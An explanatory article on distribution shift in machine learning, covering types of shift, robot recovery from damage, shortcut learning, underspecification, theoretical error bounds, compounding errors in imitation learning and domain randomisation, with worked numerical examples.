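# Why learned behaviour fails when the environment changes, and how systems can adapt

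## What counts as a change of environment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a system learned from and those it now encounters. It is a common reason why a machine-learning system that did well in testing does badly afterwards. Some systems recover and others never do, depending partly on how they learned and partly on the kind of change.

A walking robot that loses a leg shows both. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested a six-legged robot that walked at 0.24 metres per second with a standard hand-designed gait. After they removed one leg, the same gait produced about 0.04 metres per second. The robot also stored about 13,000 other gaits, found beforehand by a search in simulation for an intact body. Most of these had become useless too, but a few still worked, mainly those that had barely used the missing leg. By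 trying likely candidates, the robot got back to 0.21 metres per second. Across the four kinds of damage tested, this took about a minute. The recovery was good but incomplete, since the best stored gaits had reached 0.32 metres per second on the undamaged robot.

Some of what the robot had stored still applied after it lost the leg, but most of it didn't. Predicting which part will still apply requires knowing exactly what has changed.

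### The basic terms

Training is the stage in which a system adjusts itself to data or through practice. An agent is a system that acts, and its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does (for the robot, from sensor readings to motor commands). A strategy is one complete way of doing a task, such as a gait, a set of rules or a policy. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions leave the range that a system's builders or its training prepared it for. It is a property of the system and is distinct from a shift, which is a change in the world that often does no harm.

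### Changes in a source of data

The simplest systems to describe are those that only predict. Such a system receives an input x, say a photograph, and has to supply an answer y, say the name of the animal in it. A probability distribution P(x, y) describes the source of its data: it gives the frequency of every pairing of input and answer. There are two ways to split it, where the upright bar means "given":

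P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The three standard types of shift differ in which of these factors moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so what the classifier learned has not become false, but it may not help with cartoons.

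In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Medical diagnosis is the usual setting, because the disease determines the symptoms (*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, 2021). During an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy ones. If 1% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has about a 15% chance of being sick. If an epidemic raises the share of sick patients to 10%, the chance rises to 67%. A system trained before the epidemic will keep giving the lower figure, even though the symptom rates it learned are still correct.

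In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) itself changes. The same credit-scoring paper gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in a lender's loan policy, after which an applicant with the same income and history goes from being a good risk to a bad one.

Concept shift is the worst of the three. Under covariate shift the old answers remain correct where they apply, and under label shift a good estimate of the new frequencies allows a correction by arithmetic like that above. Under concept shift the old data can mislead the system. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type for any system that learns from examples, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which a task has two possible answers and their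 probabilities are swapped for every input. The better a system has learned the old task, the worse it will do on the new one. Concept shift can also be hard to detect. In one form of it, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so anyone who monitors only the inputs will find nothing wrong.

Real changes often combine these types, and the terminology is inconsistent. Researchers who work with data streams say "drift" where others say "shift", and some have used "concept shift" for all of these types.

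### Changes in an agent's world

P(x, y) is too coarse for an agent, because an agent's own actions help to determine what it meets next. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start from a single step of interaction. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward.) The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o of it, an action a follows, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

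p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor corresponds to a part of the interaction that can change separately. The first factor is a separate part only at the start of a run, because every later state results from the previous step. The table gives examples for a walking robot.

| Part | What it covers | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Where a run begins and how the scene is laid out | The robot starts in a different building |
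| Observation | How the state of the world becomes sensor readings | Somebody knocks the camera askew |
| Carrying out of the policy | How software and hardware compute an action from the learned parameters | Engineers round the parameters to fit a smaller chip |
| Dynamics | What follows from an action in a given state | A leg comes off |
| Reward | How the score depends on what happened | The operators start to penalise energy use |

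The third part covers only the computation of the agent's choice, so noise that disturbs a movement after the choice belongs to the dynamics. Ordinary learning alters the policy but does not count as a shift. What most people would call a change in how things look can fall under different parts. A repainted table is a change in the starting state, a light that moves during the run is a change in the dynamics, and a camera in a new position is a change in observation.

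On this account, a shift is a change in the process that generates the data, not just in the data. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent sees something different each time, but no shift occurs because the rule stays the same. A shift occurs if the obstacles start moving two cells per step or at random.

Parts of the interaction can also change while the distribution of observations stays the same. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so its observations are distributed exactly as before, at least until it moves and its movement appears reversed in the image.

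The scheme helps make claims of robustness precise. For example, evidence that a method copes with a tilted camera doesn't show that it copes with a missing leg. The scheme can't identify which part changed, so the experimenter has to know that already. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to trace a drop in performance back to its source.

Other classifications start from the world instead of the agent's interaction with it. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an environment by its space, the things in it, the processes that alter them, and the constraints on what can happen, any of which can change. His example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a new region, where kelp fouls its propellers, currents drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. This classification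 is closer to how a designer would list the hazards of a mission. The five-part scheme is better for identifying which part of the agent's learning a hazard will break, and is more useful for experiments on agents.

### When the change comes, and how fast

The environment can change between training and use, or during use. Researchers usually mean the first when they write about out-of-distribution generalisation and the second when they write about non-stationarity. Wibowo and colleagues add a combined case for settings with both. A robot's leg breaking in the middle of a mission is a combined case, because the change happens while the robot is walking and creates conditions that were absent from training.

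The speed of a change also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) counts equipment failure and the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on consumers as sudden changes, in which the new pattern replaces the old at one moment. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes two forms of slower change by what happens to the process behind the data. In gradual change, the old and new processes coexist for a while, and each new item may come from either. In incremental change, a single process alters slightly at every step. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) observed that the first few items from the new source in a gradual change are easy to mistake for random noise. A system that waits until it is sure they are not noise will be slower to adapt.

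Some changes are recurring, meaning that earlier conditions come back, as the seasons do. Recurring changes are a separate category because they alter what is worth remembering. Behaviour that worked last winter is worth keeping if winter returns every year, whereas gaits that depended on a leg are of little further use once that leg is permanently lost.

### The drop and the recovery

Langley uses the term "novelty response curve" for a plot of a system's performance over time that marks when the change occurred. Performance typically falls after the change and then rises as the system adapts, and the fall and the rise are different quantities.

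Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, describe a severe drop in performance followed by a good recovery. LocoFormer is a single controller for many kinds of legged and wheeled robots, and its designers at Skild AI trained it in simulation on a huge variety of randomly generated bodies. They then cut the lower legs off a real four-legged robot, a kind of damage absent from that training. At first the robot only stepped in place. After seven or eight seconds (the paper's figure caption says "tens of seconds"), it was swinging its thighs in wide arcs and walking on what remained of its legs. Someone who measured only the first few seconds would have recorded a failure. The opposite case is a small drop with no recovery, as when a fixed controller loses a tenth of its speed on soft ground and never regains it.

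Two numbers don't fully describe how well a system adapts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, uses four: the loss without any adaptation, the performance after one episode in the new conditions, the amount of interaction before performance settles, and the level at which it settles. *NovGrid* (2022), an earlier test environment, shows how much early and final performance can differ. An agent using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned a grid-world puzzle, which the experimenters then changed. The agent scored 0.22 after one episode and took around 300,000 further steps to settle at 0.8, which was lower than its score before the change. Whether this counts as success depends on how many steps the task allows.

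Readers who compare results should also check the definitions, because *NovGrid* and the thesis both report "resilience" but define it differently. *NovGrid* defines it as the agent's advantage over random behaviour after the change, so higher values are better. The thesis defines it as the gap between the agent's best earlier performance and its performance after the change, so lower values are better.

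An adaptive method can improve the gait a damaged robot ends up with without clearly improving its performance over the whole recovery. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, tested such a method on 108 simulated tasks with a damaged six-legged robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gait it finally chose scored 0.086 higher than the unadapted gait. A summary score that also counted the trials along the way improved by only 0.009, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Some of the gaits a robot tries while searching will be bad. These trials matter little if the robot will walk for another month, but they may be all that matters if it is on the edge of a cliff.

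### Where the adaptation happens

In-weights learning stores what a model learns in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The model then answers from those weights alone, and changing what they contain requires more training.

In-context learning adapts a model's behaviour using information in its current input, such as a few worked examples or a record of the last several seconds, while the weights stay fixed. *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) points out that the model still needs its weights, which it uses together with the context.

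LocoFormer recovered through in-context learning, since nobody retrained it after the cut. An experiment in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) shows how a network's errors can distinguish in-context from in-weight learning. The experimenters trained networks on a fixed number of small curve-fitting problems. When that number was small, a network's errors matched those of a method that assumes every new problem is one of the old ones, but when it was large, they matched those of a method that fits each problem afresh from the examples provided. Only the second method is much use when the problem is new. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses why in-context learning appears under some kinds of training data and can then fade as training continues.

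### Four answers

Designers who expect the environment to change have four main options. They can train the system beforehand on a broader range of conditions, so that less of what it meets later is new. They can give it a collection of different working strategies, called a strategy store, and let it replace the one in use when that one fails. This is strategy switching, and it is how the six-legged robot got moving again. They can also let the system change how it learns, for instance from relying on stored knowledge to exploring, or from imitation to trial and error, which is called learning-strategy switching. Finally, they can update the system after the change on the data it now meets. When a deployed model does this in use, often without anyone supplying the right answers, it is called test-time adaptation.

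The options overlap in practice. LocoFormer recovered because very broad preparation had enabled it to adapt after the legs were gone.

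## Why knowledge tuned to a narrow range of environments fails

A system can learn exactly what its training data support and still fail badly after the environment changes, even if it has no bugs and was designed carefully. Sometimes the best possible rule for the old environment is one of the worst for the new one. An invented example with two features shows how this can happen.

### The best rule for the old environment

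Suppose a warehouse trains a machine to sort parcels into fragile and sturdy, with equal numbers of each. The machine has two pieces of information: the colour of a sticker that the supplier's packers put on the box, and the thickness of the padding, which a scanner measures. A red sticker means fragile and a green one means sturdy, and this is right 95% of the time. Thick padding means fragile and thin padding means sturdy, and this is right 80% of the time. Within each kind of parcel, the errors are independent, so a wrong sticker makes misleading padding neither more nor less likely.

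The best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add their log-odds. The weight of each piece is the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. This is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 for the sticker and ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39 for the padding. The machine counts a weight as positive if the evidence points to "fragile" and negative if it points to "sturdy", then decides by the sign of the total. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sticker always determines that sign, so the best rule is to follow the sticker every time.

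Then the warehouse changes supplier, and the new packers mostly put red stickers on sturdy goods. Judging fragility by the sticker now gives the right answer only 10% of the time, while judging by the padding is right as often as before, because fragile goods need padding whoever packs them.

| Sticker | Padding | Share of parcels before | Share of parcels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 8% |
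| Right | Wrong | 19% | 2% |
| Wrong | Right | 4% | 72% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% | 18% |

The machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, while the rule it rejected would have stayed at 80%. Its confidence is also too high. When sticker and padding agree, its chance of being right, calculated from the old figures, is 76 in 77, or about 99%. After the change, the actual chance is 8 in 26, or about 31%.

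The training was sound, because the sticker was the better guide to the old supplier's parcels, and more of those parcels would only have confirmed this. A designer who expected a change of supplier might have preferred to rely on the padding, which gives higher expected accuracy if the chance of the change is above about 18%. But the training data contain no evidence about that chance.

### Shortcut learning

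The sticker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not after the environment changes. The link between padding and fragility is an invariant relation because it stays the same across environments. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently separate failures of neural networks come from relying on shortcuts.

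In one experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to about half, no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

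At least three rules would have solved the training task. The network could have classified the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same data, and all three rules would pass that test. To tell the rules apart, developers need pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

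A system's design partly determines which shortcut it takes. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have used position in this task. They add that the usual training objective for classifiers tends to make a network stop learning once it finds a simple predictor that works.

One of their practical examples closely resembles the parcel machine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there, so it could make reasonably good predictions without knowing much about pneumonia.

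Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because they have poor colour vision, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

Such systems do generalise, but in ways nobody intended. The network generalised from position, so it would presumably have called almost anything in the top right corner a star. An agent can likewise learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

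Geirhos and colleagues doubt that collecting more data is enough, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Most cows stand on grass, so a larger collection of photographs will also show most cows on grass, and a network that relies on the grass will still fail to recognise a cow at the beach. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) similarly argues that, for recent AI systems, a larger training set can't by itself remove the mismatch between training and use, since the real world always contains rare cases and keeps changing.

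The position paper presents an argument but does not test it. It also claims that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed. The claim is reasonable if it means that their weights usually stay fixed, but too strong if it rules out in-context learning, which is how LocoFormer recovered.

### When equally good models differ

The parcel machine and the star-and-moon network failed for different reasons. The sticker was the best predictor in the parcel data, so a better learner would have relied on it just as much. In the star-and-moon data, position and shape both predicted the correct answer every time, so there was no evidence for choosing one over the other.

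*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a model can fail when its environment changes. In a structural failure, the best rule for the training data has to rely on a misleading cue. One of the paper's examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The other reason is underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. If those models behave differently elsewhere, how the system copes with a change depends on an arbitrary detail of training.

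Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In the standard model, people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Let β be the number of people whom one infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and let D be the number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

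β − 1/D

The early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.25 per day. This fits both β = 0.35 with D = 10 and β = 2.25 with D = 0.5, but the first pair implies that 36% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 0.6%. The forecasts diverge only once many people have had the disease and fewer remain susceptible, and the early data don't cover that stage. Outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious, would help choose between the pairs, but more precise early counts would not.

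D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures by the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images from the ImageNet collection, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

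The average fell by 56 points, and all the copies shared that fall. The seed accounts only for the spread of a few points around the new average. Underspecification therefore explains why some copies did less badly than others, but most of the fall must come from something they shared, such as the data or the design of the network. However, the experimenters varied only the seed, and they describe their method as conservative because other equally good models might differ more.

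Their results on language models show more clearly that a model can do well without relying on a shortcut. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested each version on sentences about people in various professions, in which the wording was enough to identify the right person, and measured how closely its answers followed the actual share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had little to do with accuracy on the main task. Some versions therefore relied on the stereotype much more than others without scoring better on the ordinary test.

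A larger image model, first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, did better on average, but its copies still varied. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated images. On images with reduced contrast, it averaged 46.2%, compared with 9.1% for ResNet-50. The standard deviation between copies on these images was also larger, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's models would do on the same tests. But for a model of any age or size, if two rules give the same answers on all the training data, the data can't show which one is right, and which one the model learns depends on its design or on chance.

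### What theory can guarantee

It would be useful to know in advance how badly a model could do in a new environment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for tasks with two possible answers. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of estimates from limited samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the rule the system has learned, S is the old environment (the source) and T is the new one (the target).

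- ε_T(h) is the error in the new environment, meaning the share of answers that the rule gets wrong there.
- ε_S(h) is the same rule's error in the old environment, which training tries to reduce.
- d(S, T) measures how far the inputs have changed, in ways that matter to the kind of rule the system can learn. Take any two such rules and compare how often they disagree in the old environment with how often they disagree in the new one. The largest difference that any pair shows is ½ d(S, T).
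- λ measures whether any single rule could do well in both environments. It is the lowest total that any available rule can reach when its errors in the two environments are added together.

The proof assumes that some rule does well in both environments. If the learned rule also does well in the old environment, the two rules must mostly agree there. If the inputs haven't changed much, the rules will still mostly agree in the new environment, so the learned rule will mostly be right there too.

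The theory is well suited to a spam filter that moves to a new user. Ben-David and colleagues note that people receive different mail but generally agree on what counts as spam, so λ should be small. The distance d can be estimated without labelling the new messages, by training a classifier to tell the old user's mail from the new user's. The worse the classifier does, the closer the two environments are.

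The theory is much less useful under concept shift. If the inputs stay the same but every correct answer flips, d is zero. A rule that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time, and for every possible rule the two errors add up to 100%. So λ is 1 and the limit on the error is 105%, which every system meets because no error rate can exceed 100%. Finding out that λ is large requires correct answers from the new environment, which a system in use often lacks.

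The parcel example shows a further weakness. The sticker and the padding disagree on 23% of the old parcels and 74% of the new ones, which gives ½ d = 0.51. The best single rule for both suppliers is to follow the padding, with an error of 20% in each case, so λ = 0.40. The limits are then:

| Rule | Old error + ½ d + λ | Upper limit on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sticker | 0.05 + 0.51 + 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
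| Follow the padding | 0.20 + 0.51 + 0.40 | 1.11 | 0.20 |

Both limits hold, but the rule with the lower limit fails. The distance and λ are the same for every rule, so the limits differ only in the old error. Choosing the rule with the lowest limit would therefore select the sticker, as ordinary training does.

More data from the old environment doesn't solve this. Tian (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 2*, presents a related limit with separate terms for covariate shift, concept shift and the error from learning from a finite sample. Only the last term shrinks as the old sample grows.

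### How an agent's errors compound

The theory above treats each input as independent of the system's earlier answers. If the parcel machine missorts one parcel, the next parcel is no harder to sort. But an agent's mistake can make its next input harder, because each action affects what it will encounter next.

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from records of an expert's actions, shows the problem. Suppose a driving agent learns from an expert who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The records contain no examples of how to get back from the edge. A small steering error takes the agent off centre, where it has less training and is more likely to make another error. The road and the car are the same as in training, but the agent's own actions have caused a distribution shift.

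Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, and the agent has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step as long as it stays in situations that the expert would visit. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, the agent never recovers, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, one at the second step spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

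ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the result in its usual form:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over the task, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert's policy. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, independent mistakes would spoil 0.1 steps on average, while the T² limit allows up to 10. Doubling the task's length doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the second to 40.

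A change that would lower a classifier's accuracy by a few percentage points can ruin an agent's whole run, partly because the agent has a chance of making a mistake at every step. Suppose a change in lighting raises a driving agent's chance of a mistake from 0.1% to 1% per step. Its chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps then rises from about 10% to 63%. If the agent can't recover from mistakes, one may ruin the run.

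The T² result is a worst case, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. The damage depends on whether the agent can get back to situations it knows. A robot that stumbles and regains its footing loses a few steps instead of the rest of the run. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* identifies the main weakness of plain imitation as the lack of recovery, which the expert's records don't teach. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes in which control passes slowly from the expert to the learner, so that the learner practises in situations that its own actions bring about. They proved stronger guarantees for this approach, and it did better in a racing game and in Mario Bros.

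### What simulated evolution suggests about past environments

In all these cases, the system's past lacked something it later needed. It is less obvious what sort of past would have been better. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) studied this question with simulated evolution, which they argue follows the same principles as machine learning.

The simulated organisms resembled insects with four modules, such as front wings and antennae, each of which had two useful forms. A network of interacting genes controlled their development. The full class contained eight body plans, each ideal in a different environment. The population evolved in only three of the eight environments, which alternated at a fixed interval. After 24 million generations, the experimenters gave the evolved gene network random starting conditions and recorded which bodies it tended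 to produce.

The results depended heavily on how long each environment lasted:

| Generations before each switch | What the evolved network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body, ideal in none of the three environments |
| 40,000 | All three past bodies and, less often, three new ones from the class |
| 2 million | The bodies for the first two environments |
| 4 million | The body for the first environment only |

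When the environment switched most slowly, the population went through all three environments twice but stayed fixed on the solution to the first. When it switched fastest, the population settled on whichever form of each module was most often useful. Of these four rates, the intermediate one was the only one at which the network retained all three past solutions and recombined their parts into new ones.

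Even so, the network generalised only weakly. It produced the past bodies too often, and no rate of switching led it to produce the whole class. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, concluded that the rate of change could produce memory but not generalisation. The 2017 version says more cautiously that the rate of change does not always produce good generalisation.

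A pressure towards simplicity made a much bigger difference. When the experimenters penalised each connection between genes, so that evolution favoured sparser networks, the population came to produce all eight bodies after experiencing the same three environments. This is probably because a sparse network has too few connections to store each body as a whole, so it has to represent the modules separately. The penalty had to be moderate, because a very strong one prevented the network from learning anything. Random noise in the environments also helped, but only slightly.

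Without the penalty or the noise, the population's match to the three past environments kept improving as evolution continued, but its match to the full class of eight improved at first and then got worse. This is overfitting, where a system learns the peculiarities of its examples at the expense of what they have in common.

These simulations modelled a very simple kind of organism, and the environments suited the test because each new one required a new combination of modules that had already been useful. An environment that required a new kind of wing would have been a much harder test. Still, the outcome ranged from one body to all eight, even though the number of past environments was always the same. The number of environments a system has experienced is therefore a poor measure of how well prepared it is.

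What varied between the suppliers also matters. If each supplier had sent half of the training parcels, the sticker would have been right only 52.5% of the time. Its weight would have been 0.10, against 1.39 for the padding, and the same training procedure would have selected the padding. Adding ten more suppliers who all used the stickers in the old way would have made no difference.

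## The case for preparing before the change

If a system is already robust when its environment changes, it doesn't have to detect the change, search for another strategy or learn from mistakes. This matters most where the first mistake could do serious damage, as with a robot near a cliff edge, or where the system will get no feedback on its mistakes. Designers can prepare a system by training it more broadly. They can also make it ignore any relation that varies between its training environments, so that a later change in that relation does no harm.

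### Randomising the simulator

Robots learn slowly and break easily, so engineers often train them in simulation, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. With domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulator at random and hope that the real world will fall within the range of variation. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. A controller then can't exploit the simulator's quirks, because they keep changing.

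In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator randomised the positions and textures of the objects, the textures of the table, floor and robot, the lighting, and the camera's position and angle. It also added a random number of distractor objects, up to ten. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, and were not meant to look realistic. Only the object's size and shape stayed the same. Randomising the texture made it useless as a cue, much as the parcel machine gives almost no weight to a sticker that is right half the time.

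The networks trained only on simulated images located real objects to within 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these networks picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

The experimenters also removed one kind of variation at a time. When they left distractors out of training, the average error on photographs of a single object barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but the error on photographs with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Extra images did not make up for missing variety. With only 1,000 textures, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000 images.

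Choosing how much to randomise is difficult. If the ranges are too narrow, the real world falls outside them, and if they are too wide, the robot may never learn the task. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for a five-fingered hand at OpenAI:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with settings measured on the real robot.
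2. The algorithm picks one setting, such as the size of the cube, and fixes it at the edge of its current range. It draws the other settings at random from their own ranges.
3. It records how well the policy does there. Once it has enough results, it compares their average with two thresholds.
4. If the average is above the upper threshold, it widens the range at that edge. If the average is below the lower threshold, it narrows the range.
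5. The policy keeps training on environments drawn from all the current ranges, and the cycle repeats.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although gravity on the real hand would always be about 9.8. The team compared these automatically set ranges with ranges that engineers had chosen. The task was to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row.

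| Policy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The top two rows give the fair comparison because their policies differed only in their training environments. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the one with the broader training did much better on the real hand. Each real-world figure comes from only ten trials, so the exact values are uncertain. An earlier policy that used the hand-set ranges had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after changes to the hardware and the simulation.

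Preparing for a broad range of conditions took a lot of training. The best policy for the Rubik's cube trained for months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Standard software chose the moves, and sensors inside the cube tracked how its faces were turned. With those sensors, the hand completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials, but it completed none using cameras alone.

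Broad training also taught the hand to adapt. Its network had a memory, and the team expected that if the network couldn't memorise a solution for every environment, it would learn to identify the one it was in. In simulation, they disabled a random joint partway through a run. Failures rose sharply and then fell as the hand continued, with no change to the network's weights. However, the hand never performed quite as well as it did when the joint was disabled from the start, and even then it never fully matched an intact hand.

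### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

A method can improve a model's results after a change simply by making the model better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate this effect from robustness. They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The model that ends at 76% is more accurate after the shift, but it has lost far more. Their measure, effective robustness, is

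ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the expected shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary models that score 90% on the standard test usually score 80% on the shifted test, a model that scores 90% on the first and 76% on the second has an effective robustness of −4 points.

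Positive effective robustness (ρ) isn't enough to make a method worthwhile, because a method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests. Some models in the study were trained on images altered to fool them. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points when the shifted test used the worst frame from each short stretch of video. Yet models of one standard design with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than the same design without it.

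Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that, on a suitable scale, plotting accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on the original test gave close to a straight line. Most techniques designed to increase robustness did not raise a model above this line on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and its benefit was small. On a new version of the ImageNet test, three models trained this way were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points above the line. Another model, trained on the same 300 million images as the last of these, was 0.23 points below it.

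*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the study to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of shift. The line accounted for at least 99% of the variation between models on four alternative tests for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 98% on satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as neural networks. More training data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

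Their theoretical account uses two classes of data that each form a bell-shaped cloud. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share x of the curve lies. Then, approximately,

z(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · z(old accuracy)

where α is the factor by which the shift changes the distance between the classes and γ is the factor by which it changes their spread. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 80% accuracy on the old data gets 72% on the new data, one with 95% gets 88%, and one with 99% gets 95%. A designer who can't foresee the change can then prepare for it by making the model better at its present task.

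The result assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the model relies on. This was false in the parcel example, because the new supplier reversed the cue that the best rule used. Real data can also depart from the line. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a hospital absent from training. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

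The line can even slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the answer, and corrupted many of the training labels. Among networks that had memorised all the corrupted labels, those that were more accurate on familiar data did worse on shifted data. The usual upward slope returned when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when the networks stopped short of memorising the errors.

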